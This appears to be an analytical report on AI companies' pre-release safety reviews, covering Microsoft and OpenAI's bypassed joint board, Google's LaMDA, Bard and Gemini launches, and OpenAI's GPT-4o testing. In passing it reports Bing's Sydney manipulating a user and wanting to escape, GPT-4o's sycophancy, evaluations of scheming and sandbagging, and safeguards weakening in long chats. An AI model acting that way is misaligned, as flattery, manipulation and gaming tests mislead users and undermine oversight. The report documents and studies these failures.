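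For each review, staff prepared detailed documents on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The evidence could include testers' attempts to make the model misbehave, and evaluations by outsiders. The review also covered the search for abilities that the companies hadn't yet discovered. The board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

After the board approved a model, Microsoft ran its own review of the model inside the finished product, where the company could add protections and measure whether they worked. Microsoft also had a Responsible AI Council, where senior managers met to deal with difficult questions. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, co-chaired the council.

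It is unclear who sat on the joint board and how it voted. If each company's members could block a release, the board was a promising consensus-seeking structure, because the two companies knew different things about a model and its users. The paperwork also put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to launch. But none of this helped until somebody decided a model needed review and sent it to the board.

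Much of the sworn evidence about the board comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and also founded a competitor, xAI. Musk sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, and the case went to a jury in spring 2026. His lawyers had an obvious reason to present testimony that made OpenAI look careless.

One of these witnesses was Helen Toner, an OpenAI director who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. This suggests the early reviews were fairly rough. Even if the board had reviewed the India test, it might have approved it.

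### The test in India

The earliest public record of the test is a post on Microsoft's support site, dated 23 November 2022, about "rude" replies from a chatbot called "Sidney". Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at the data company Nomic, found the post in February 2023 and passed it to the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* reported that Microsoft had tested the chatbot in India and Indonesia between November and January. According to Semafor, Microsoft did not reveal the Indian test at first, but Futurism later wrote that a company spokesperson seemed to confirm the earlier testing.

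The forum post shows that people were using the chatbot, but not whether the safety board had approved it. The evidence that Microsoft skipped the review comes from later reporting, mainly by two publications. The first was the *Wall Street Journal*, where Keach Hagey published an extract from a book about OpenAI. According to Windows Central's summary of Hagey's account, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. One of OpenAI's independent directors learned of this from an employee after a directors' meeting that Altman had attended.

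Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz told what seems to be the same story in the *New Yorker* in April 2026 and named more of the people involved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. An employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the required review "just was kind of completely ignored".

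The claim that the review was missing is more credible because a former employee was willing to be quoted by name. The two reports may share sources, though, so the second adds less than a fully independent account would. They also leave open whether OpenAI's leaders agreed to the test. Mowshowitz's earlier post, *OpenAI #12*, summarised Hagey's article as showing that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test. But Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway.

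If Altman allowed the test, executives at both companies bypassed their joint safety board. If OpenAI objected and Microsoft proceeded, OpenAI's formal say over the use of its own model had little practical effect. Either way, Altman apparently did not tell OpenAI's directors afterwards, so they could not demand a review or an explanation.

Mowshowitz also argues that the test may have done lasting damage, because text about the chatbot entered the data used to train later models. This is speculative, and any such effect probably came more from the heavy publicity after the chatbot's public launch than from a small test that few people outside India and Indonesia had noticed.

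### From "Sidney" to the public launch

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited set of users in February 2023. Within days, the chatbot's replies had alarmed many of them. In a long exchange with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, it gave its name as Sydney and wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved Roose, and that he was "not happily married". Business Today (2023) reported that other users received insults, lies and sulking replies, and that the chatbot claimed to identify its enemies.

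The complaint from November resembles the milder part of this behaviour, and Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* concluded that the earlier version had similar problems. Both versions used the same name, spelled differently. However, the public evidence from the test consists largely of complaints on a support forum, whereas many journalists and users published their conversations after the launch. The Indian version may have been just as strange without anyone publishing the worst of it, or it may only have been rude.

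Microsoft's account of its preparations makes the similarity harder to excuse. The company wrote that experts had attacked the chatbot in many rounds of testing before the limited launch, and that other testers had searched extensively for problems in ordinary use. Yet ordinary users had complained about its manner during a test more than two months before that launch. Perhaps these complaints, the most useful result of that test, never reached the people preparing the launch, or perhaps those people read them and considered rudeness acceptable in a preview.

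Business Today, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI warned Microsoft before Bing's February launch that inaccurate and peculiar replies would be hard to reduce, and that Microsoft launched regardless. This warning could be the source of the claim that OpenAI opposed the Indian test, although OpenAI may have given advice on both occasions. In February, at least, OpenAI knew the model best but seems to have been able only to advise Microsoft, not to stop the launch. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models that the joint board reviewed, but doesn't say there whether the review came before Bing's launch.

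After the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns to stop the chatbot from going off course. Microsoft needed several months of work before users could have longer conversations without such outbursts. It later described both the conversation limits and the gradual launch as ways of managing risk. The gradual launch reduced the number of people affected. But Microsoft added the five-turn limit after the public failure to fix a product already in use, so the limit doesn't show that the safety check before release worked.

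None of this came close to the severe harms that today's safety frameworks are meant to prevent, since a rude chatbot in a search engine mostly embarrasses the company that owns it. The missing review matters more as a sign of how the companies treated the rule, because the same board was supposed to review much more capable models later.

### Murati's account of a second model

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described the second episode in a video deposition shown to the jury in May 2026. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the safety board, as Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (2026). Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No", according to the claim-checking site Lenz. She also testified that she had checked with Jason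 Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing".

The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mowshowitz names it in his summary of Hagey's article, and Musk's lawyer Steven Molo named it in court, according to Piedmont Exedra. According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI's head lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to the legal department. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Altman also testified at the trial, where his trustworthiness was a recurring subject. He does not appear to have answered this allegation directly, and neither Kwon nor OpenAI appears to have replied publicly to Murati's testimony.

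Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman and Kwon gave her different accounts. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied, because he might have misunderstood a lawyer or asked a slightly different question than Murati did. Hagey's reporting adds little independent support. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had compiled a file of complaints about Altman that included this one, but the file relied heavily on screenshots from Murati, who was probably also a source for Hagey's article.

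Murati has since founded a competing company, and she testified that Altman undermined her. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reported that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify dismissing him. That makes it less likely that she invented the story to get rid of him.

It is also uncertain whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. Molo contended that Altman released it without one, but a lawyer's contention is not evidence. AI Directory, a much less established source than the court reports, wrote that Murati made sure the model went to the board anyway. If so, it went there only because one executive doubted what her boss had told her and contacted the lawyer he had cited.

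There was a reasonable case for an exemption. Mowshowitz, who is very critical of Altman, thought skipping the board was "not crazy" for this model and objected mainly to the alleged lie. If the board had already examined GPT-4, a full review of a cheaper version might have found little new. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert on nonprofits, was stricter. Asked to assume that Molo's version was true, he said directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. This seems right, because people who skip a review can't know what it would have found.

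### Who decides that a review is needed

The test in India began before anyone had obtained the safety board's decision, and the argument over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether to ask for one. There is no sign in either episode that the board voted to approve a dangerous model or that someone overruled its refusal. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, lost an argument over Challenger and could later describe it to investigators. When a review is skipped, nobody has lost an argument and there is no written refusal, which may be why the directors learned of the India test from an employee after a meeting.

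In both cases, people could disagree about whether a review was required. Microsoft's description covers a model's "first release or downstream deployment", and a test on members of the public seems to count as one or the other. But Microsoft wrote that description in 2023, and staff in 2022 may not have regarded a small trial as a release. For GPT-4 Turbo, the question was harder to settle because the requirement depended on a model's ability. One could argue that any version of GPT-4 was over the threshold and needed a review, or that the board had already reviewed a model of that ability and didn't need to review another.

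Asking the legal department doesn't fully resolve such doubts. A lawyer can say whether the companies' rules require a review, but a model the rules don't cover may still behave in ways nobody has examined. The lawyer may also have only the launch team's account of how much the model has changed. The safety board was better placed to decide whether a review was worthwhile, because that is partly a technical judgement.

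Bypassing the board also undoes the benefit of having two companies involved. Both companies may formally have had to approve a release, but Microsoft seems to have been able to launch in India without OpenAI's approval. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, requiring one approval instead of two lets through far more unsafe releases.

A company could make its safety board harder to bypass by letting the board itself decide whether a model is exempt and requiring a written reason for each exemption. For GPT-4 Turbo, this might have taken the board an afternoon, and Murati would not have had to compare two executives' recollections. A stronger protection would be a technical block that kept engineers from connecting a new model to a public product until the board had recorded its decision. Both measures would cause some needless delays, particularly for small tests, which are often meant to find problems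 while few people are affected.

Reviewers also need a way to correct false reports about what they have decided. Hagey reported that in winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the joint board had approved only one, according to the summary of Hagey's account in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The other two may have been awaiting a decision, so this doesn't prove that the joint board had refused anything. But directors who believed that all three had been approved would have had no reason to ask about the other two.

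OpenAI's directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, but they depended on him for much of their information. McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and listed resistance to oversight among their concerns. The directors dismissed him in November 2023, but he soon returned, and McCauley and Toner left the board. Mowshowitz argues that they dismissed Altman because of his alleged dishonesty and treatment of colleagues, not because of safety. But some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety reviews, so the two reasons are hard to separate.

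Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Experienced directors might be quicker to ask whether a launch had been reviewed, but McCauley, a director since 2018, still needed an employee to tell her what had happened in India. The directors' safety committee has since gained the power to halt a release, but it can use that power only if it learns of the release in time.

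## Google: LaMDA held back, Bard and Gemini released

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had had a chatbot for more than two years and had repeatedly refused to release it. Less than four months later, Google launched a chatbot called Bard, although two of its reviewers had recommended against the launch. The company's written principles, review team and senior council were largely the same in both cases, so its formal structure probably doesn't explain the different results.

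### How Google approved AI products

Google published its AI Principles in 2018. They list seven objectives, including that AI should be "built and tested for safety", and four kinds of technology the company would not build. If a technology carried a material risk of harm, Google promised to proceed only where it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", which on paper put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to launch.

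Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes three levels of review. At the first level, product teams had their own specialists in privacy and safety. The second level consisted of a central team called Responsible Innovation and separate committees for areas such as cloud computing and health. The top level was the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of senior executives from product, research and business. The council handled the hardest cases and set policies that applied to several products.

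Reviewers could stop a project, at least in some areas. According to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, a review could end in approval, approval with conditions or "non-approval", and the council made the final decision on applications that might affect several product areas. The cloud division was especially strict about custom AI projects and in effect required consensus, since all four senior executives on a committee had to agree to each one. The committee turned down many proposals for systems to judge people's creditworthiness, and the division then paused all such custom work because of the risk of discrimination.

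The main weakness was that product teams usually decided whether to ask for a review. Google said a team "can request" one before launch. Two employees said in Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside the cloud division, though research in sensitive areas such as biometrics had to have one.

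Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were an exception. In 2021 the council decided that research on them could continue cautiously, but Google should not launch one without a full review. That requirement left less room for the kind of argument OpenAI later had over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review.

### Meena and LaMDA

The chatbot began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. Google first described it publicly in a 2020 research paper, under the name Meena. The team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the chatbot until 2020, said they refused because it didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. His account appears in *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a *Wall Street Journal* article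 republished by Fox Business.

Noam Shazeer joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. Shazeer had helped develop the transformer, the type of AI model behind ChatGPT. He and De Freitas tried to have LaMDA built into Google Assistant, the company's virtual helper, and asked for a public demonstration. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives wouldn't let the public try it. In May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. De Freitas and Shazeer left late that year to found the company Character, which released its own chatbot in 2022.

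Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company decided against it after his claims caused controversy among staff. He appears to be the only source for this account. Google later fired him and said his concerns had no merit. The company did let some outsiders use LaMDA in an experimental app called AI Test Kitchen. By the end of 2022, LaMDA had gone through eleven reviews, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

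There is good evidence that safety was one reason for the long wait. The Responsible Innovation team had documented that chatbots could give false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people harass others on a large scale. Google was similarly cautious with its image generator, Imagen, in 2022. Reviewers worried about fake images of real people, so the developers at first stopped the system from generating any people, even in internal tests. They relaxed this rule after using 20,000 artificial faces to check that a filter could block realistic ones. Google still didn't release Imagen to the public, because it produced stereotyped images, for example of people in different professions. The company gave specific findings for this decision, so safety was probably not just an excuse.

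A few weeks before ChatGPT's release, Google research executive Zoubin Ghahramani explained the company's caution about what it released, saying it would not be responsible at that stage to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls" (Fortune, 2023).

Reputation also mattered. Current and former employees told the *Wall Street Journal* that years of controversy over AI had made executives wary that a public demonstration could damage Google's reputation and its search advertising business, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion. Shazeer later similarly said that a large company had more to lose than to gain from a product that could say anything.

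The claim that Google held LaMDA back to protect search revenue is harder to assess. Google had a motive, because people who get a direct answer from a chatbot may click on fewer links and advertisements. De Freitas and Shazeer had told colleagues that chatbots would transform search, so at least some people at Google knew of this possibility. But Google did not give this reason in any of the reported refusals, and a fear of embarrassing errors would also have led executives to protect the search business. Concern about lost advertising probably added to their caution without being the main cause.

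Meena and LaMDA probably count as cases where a safety check delayed a release, since Google's leaders cited safety when they refused to release them and the reviewers had identified real problems. But waiting also seemed to carry little commercial risk at the time. No competitor had a popular chatbot, and the status quo suited Google's largest business. Because safety and commercial interest both favoured waiting, the refusals provide little evidence about how much power the reviewers had.

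### The launch of Bard

Pichai declared a "code red" after ChatGPT became popular, and the review council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release to discuss Google's plans. Google created a "Green Lane" that pushed the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them faster. It also planned to let development teams run their own reviews and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. The *New York Times* obtained a slide presentation about the new approach, which is described in an article republished by Khaleej Times.

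Kent Walker, Google's chief lawyer, told the council that Pichai, the chief executive, was pushing hard for releases, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, another republished *New York Times* article. Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, attended the meeting and later described it to her staff. In a recording of that conversation, she paraphrased Walker's message as "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line." She added that some executives said they would maintain safety standards.

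In December, Gennai told her team that it might have to compromise. Google scored each product in several categories to judge whether it was ready. Child safety still required 100%, she said, but a product might need only 80% or 85% on fairness instead of 99%. Google was therefore changing the standard for reviews as well as their speed.

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. One employee who tried Bard before its launch wrote that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another wrote that its scuba diving advice could kill someone. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it.

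In March, two members of Gennai's team submitted their risk evaluation and recommended blocking the release. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. A former employee, who may have been one of the earlier sources, gave a similar account in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

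Gennai told the *New York Times* that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions in the analysis and added further risks to it. In a statement to Bloomberg, she said that the decision wasn't hers alone and that she had sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. She said they decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate, with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

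Gennai didn't deny that the recommendation had disappeared, and she explained why she thought it didn't belong in the document. The two accounts disagree mainly about whether she made the risks look smaller, and outsiders would need both drafts to judge that. Even if her version covered the risks more completely, it left out an important fact for senior leaders, which is that the people who examined the product thought it shouldn't launch. Similarly, William Lucas at NASA heard that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and resolved it, but not that its engineers still objected.

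Gennai's explanation also conflicts with how Google had described its reviews. Under Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, reviewers decide whether the company should pursue an application, unless it might affect several products, in which case a council of senior executives decides. That exception supports her claim that the final decision belonged to people above her team, but it doesn't explain why the reviewers couldn't give those people a recommendation. Bloomberg's sources said Google's leaders chose the word "experiment" because they thought the public might then forgive a product's faults. If so, Google chose the label partly for public relations, and the label also prevented the reviewers from recommending against the launch.

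### Why the same reviewers got a different result

The four questions have different answers for the two chatbots, even though the organisation chart had barely changed:

| | Meena and LaMDA, 2020 to 2022 | Bard, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could say no | Senior executives, who did so repeatedly | Senior executives, under pressure from the chief executive to launch |
| Who had to prove their case | Researchers who wanted a release | In practice, reviewers who wanted a delay |
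| Who saw the evidence | Reviewers, over eleven reviews | Reviewers, then executives who received Gennai's revised analysis |
| Who decided whether the check applied | The senior council, from 2021 | Bard had a review, but its status as an experiment limited what reviewers could recommend |

Google may have released Bard because the product had improved, but the lower fairness threshold suggests that the standard had changed more than the product. Bard drew partly on the technology of LaMDA, which Google said it had made safer and more accurate over the years. Some employees thought that the company had tested Bard enough and that it was safer than competing chatbots. A limited launch with disclaimers also carries less risk than adding a chatbot to the main search page. These are reasonable arguments, but the reviewers knew about the safeguards and still thought Bard wasn't ready.

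Another possible reason for the change is that Google had weakened its ethics staff. In late 2020 and early 2021 it pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its research on ethical AI, after a dispute over a paper about the risks of language models, though Google has denied firing Gebru. Layoffs in January 2023 removed at least three more people from the responsible AI team, including its head of governance. These departures may have made the remaining staff less willing to object. But Google held LaMDA back for more than a year after Gebru and Mitchell left, so their departure can't be the main reason for the change.

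Competition is the most convincing explanation. After ChatGPT's release, Google might lose part of its search business if it waited, and Pichai made launching a priority. Google's reviewers were also supposed to consider the harm of not launching. That is sensible for a tool that helps doctors diagnose disease, but when companies are competing to launch, almost any delay can seem harmful to the company.

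Google's reviewers could therefore stop a product as long as the executives above them were willing to listen. In 2022, Google had moved the Responsible Innovation team into its company-wide compliance office. This should have made the team more independent of the product divisions, but it didn't protect the team from pressure from the chief executive. Central review is usually meant to restrain divisions that are too eager to launch, and it is of little use when the company's leaders are too eager themselves.

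The long delay before Bard also didn't keep chatbots from the public, because people could use Character's and OpenAI's instead. Google bore most of the commercial cost of waiting, and the public was only partly protected. This helps explain why executives didn't want to be careful alone a second time, though it doesn't make the delay a mistake.

### Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In April 2023, a month after Bard's launch, Google merged its research group Google Brain with DeepMind, the London AI lab it had bought in 2014. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, develops the Gemini models that Google uses across its products. This makes the company less divisional than it was in 2021, because many product teams now depend on one unit's model. A decision about a new Gemini model affects search, cloud computing and the consumer app together.

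It is harder to tell who approves these models. In February 2025, Google's safety framework named three bodies that might approve a plan for handling a dangerous ability: an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Trust and Safety Compliance Council. The framework has since changed. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, calls the new governance section "thin" and criticises the company's reliance on its own judgement. According to Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development*, Google's latest progress report describes several layers of oversight covering the whole life of an AI system. More layers may help, but the Bard case suggests that what each layer passes on matters more than how many there are.

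Google again used the word "experimental" for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it made available free to anyone on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety results. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the company hadn't published a model card because it considered the release experimental. A spokesperson also said that Google had tested the model internally before the release.

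Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, promising to be open about its safety evaluations unless this would increase risk or disproportionately reveal commercially sensitive information. Fortune (2025) asked whether Google had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to the government institutes that test AI in Britain and the United States, and Google didn't answer. It had given the British institute earlier Gemini models, but TIME reported in August 2025 that the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release.

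Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called it "meager" and criticised it for leaving out key results, such as whether testers could get the model to give instructions for biological weapons. As Fortune reported, he thought the late and incomplete card suggested that Google hadn't finished its testing.

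The tests may have been late, but a late report doesn't prove it. Google may have had the results on 25 March and not yet written them up. The timing of the British institute's access is a more serious problem if TIME's report is right, because an outside test can't delay a release that has already happened. The experimental label is also a weak defence for a product that anyone could use for free. A small trial can limit harm, but the label didn't stop people looking for dangerous help from using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

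Google required less of itself before the public release of both Bard and Gemini 2.5 Pro because it labeled them experimental. The label affected reviewers' right to recommend against the launch of Bard and the publication of evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company could avoid this problem by basing its requirements on what a model can do and how many people can use it.

### The Gemini 4 releases

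Google's safety reports have become much more detailed since then. In November 2025 the company published a separate report on severe risks for Gemini 3 Pro, describing tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and AI research. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with six for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers testing by outsiders, how well the safeguards resist attack, and whether the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them. Google also concludes in it that the model doesn't significantly speed up AI research as a whole, though it automates some parts of the work.

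These reports give outsiders far more to check than the Bard reviewers' unpublished draft did, but they are less useful for judging how Google decides whether to release a model. A reader can learn what testers found and which safeguards Google added without learning whether any reviewer wanted to wait or who would have had to agree to a delay.

Google released each of its first two Gemini 4 models in stages. It announced Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it to cybersecurity defenders first (Riley, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, 2026). On 13 October, it opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

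Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October. Google called it its strongest model and said it was good at finding security flaws, checking whether attackers could exploit them, and writing fixes. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reported that some cybersecurity defenders got access first and Google planned to add trusted partners gradually through its Fairwind Program. Google promised everyone else access "as soon as possible" and said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. On 10 November, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

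Google's stated reason for the restriction was largely safety. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page says that governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies get early access so that they can strengthen their defences before new threats arrive. It warns that the same abilities could become a powerful threat in the wrong hands. The restriction also had a downside for Google, which had to keep its best model from most of its customers for almost two weeks.

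Other explanations are possible. Google may have waited partly for the government's tests, in which case it was not acting only on its own findings. A staged launch also helps a company manage demand and attract attention, though there is no direct evidence that either motivated Google here.

Argon and Carbon each became generally available exactly 13 days after their announcement, even though Carbon was better at cybersecurity work. This suggests the delay was routine, because the two delays would probably have differed if Google had been waiting to fix a particular problem or finish a particular test. Two releases are too few to be sure, and a fixed head start for defenders may still be a good policy. Carbon counts as a restricted release with a safety purpose, but it is a weaker example of a safety check delaying a release than OpenAI's restriction of GPT-6 Astra, which followed a specific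 safety finding.

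## OpenAI's two GPT-4o launches, 2024 and 2025

On 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound. Staff later said they had only about a week to test it for dangerous abilities. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Some OpenAI testers had said before the release that the new version felt wrong.

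Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was chief executive at both launches. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in force in May 2024, gave him the final say on a release unless the board reversed his decision, as does the 2025 version. Altman lacked the majority of votes that usually protects a founder. But he had returned five days after the board dismissed him in November 2023, which may have made later directors slower to overrule him.

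OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The rules were less strict about timing than about risk, and they described pausing a release as a last resort.

### A launch date set before the tests

The *Washington Post* described the safety testing of GPT-4o in July 2024, in an article that the Sun Journal republished. Three people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Many employees were dismayed, although they expected the model to pass.

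A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave a more favourable account. He confirmed that the tests took a single week and said this was enough, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". He had seen the problem coming in April and agreed with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

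The fallback plan was sensible because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without committing to the newest version. But it could only help with problems the team found before the launch, and the testing may not have been finished by then. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) cites a source who said that staff had nine days for testing and worked more than 20 hours a day. The preliminary assessment was that GPT-4o was safe, but staff had not completed or verified all the tests by launch day. Safety teams begged Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, but this time she said the date could not change. According to the article's sources, OpenAI had chosen the date to draw attention away from Google.

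OpenAI denied this and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine release dates. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held told the *Post* that the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published almost three months after the launch, supports part of that answer. According to the card, staff tested the model throughout its development and then did a "final sweep", so the week probably refers to that last round. More than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions from early March to late June, mostly on speech. OpenAI launched GPT-4o with text output only, so the safety check seems to have delayed the voice feature. Two independent research organisations, METR and Apollo Research, assessed the model's ability to act autonomously and to scheme against its overseers. They found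 little cause for alarm, but they did this work after the text release, so it couldn't have delayed that release.

The main dispute about the results is over persuasion. The Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of "borderline medium". GPT-4o's political articles and chats were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. According to Kahn and colleagues' source, a safety researcher told coworkers after the launch that the true rating might be "high". Under OpenAI's rules, a "high" rating would have blocked the release until safeguards lowered the risk. OpenAI said the later tests had a methodological flaw, and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely.

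Outsiders can't tell who was right about the rating. Safe use by many people is also better evidence about common problems than about rare and severe ones. But even if OpenAI was right, its staff were still arguing about how to measure persuasion after the launch. With more time, they could have had that argument beforehand.

Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future. That September, OpenAI released its next major model, o1. Kahn and colleagues reported that many of Murati's teams thought it wasn't ready, that some staff considered it unsafe, and that their objections were overruled. Altman was reportedly eager to impress investors during a funding round. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, replied that the release had shown rigorous testing. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the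 UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards of another OpenAI model. These cases strongly suggest that time pressure remained a problem, though they don't prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

### What the lawsuits allege

Several families have since sued OpenAI over GPT-4o. Matthew and Maria Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, and that Altman moved the launch up when he learned of Google's plans. It also alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned testing to one week and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the claims about the shortened tests and Altman's role.

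These complaints add less evidence than they seem to. The Raines attribute the one-week figure to press reports, which describe Murati, not Altman, refusing to move the date. Altman may well have set the date that Murati felt unable to change, but the families would need internal documents or testimony to show it. OpenAI has told the court that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

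The Raines make a stronger point about what the tests measured, citing results that OpenAI published with its later model GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. If that explains the lower score, another month of single-question tests would have produced the same reassuring result, and the extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to design a different test.

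### The update that flattered users

The April 2025 update involved no comparable rush. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several measures, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's review of the episode, concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. Sycophancy here means flattering users, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger or encouraging impulsive acts.

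Engineers made many versions of the update, kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and compared these in tests with small groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users preferred the answers from one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

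Before the launch, experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI's review, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the people who approved the launch knew about it, they had a more specific warning than OpenAI's review suggests.

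OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although under its own guidelines the model was supposed to avoid it, and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The company therefore had to weigh good scores and happy users against what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched because of users' positive signals, and later called this "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account names the person who made the final decision.

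The evidence in favour of HH was also weaker than it looked. The training had rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, and the user trial counted thumbs-up clicks and preferences as signs of quality. A model that had learned to please people would do well in that trial because of that flaw, so the trial was not an independent check on the training. The expert testers were judging by a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than their small number might suggest.

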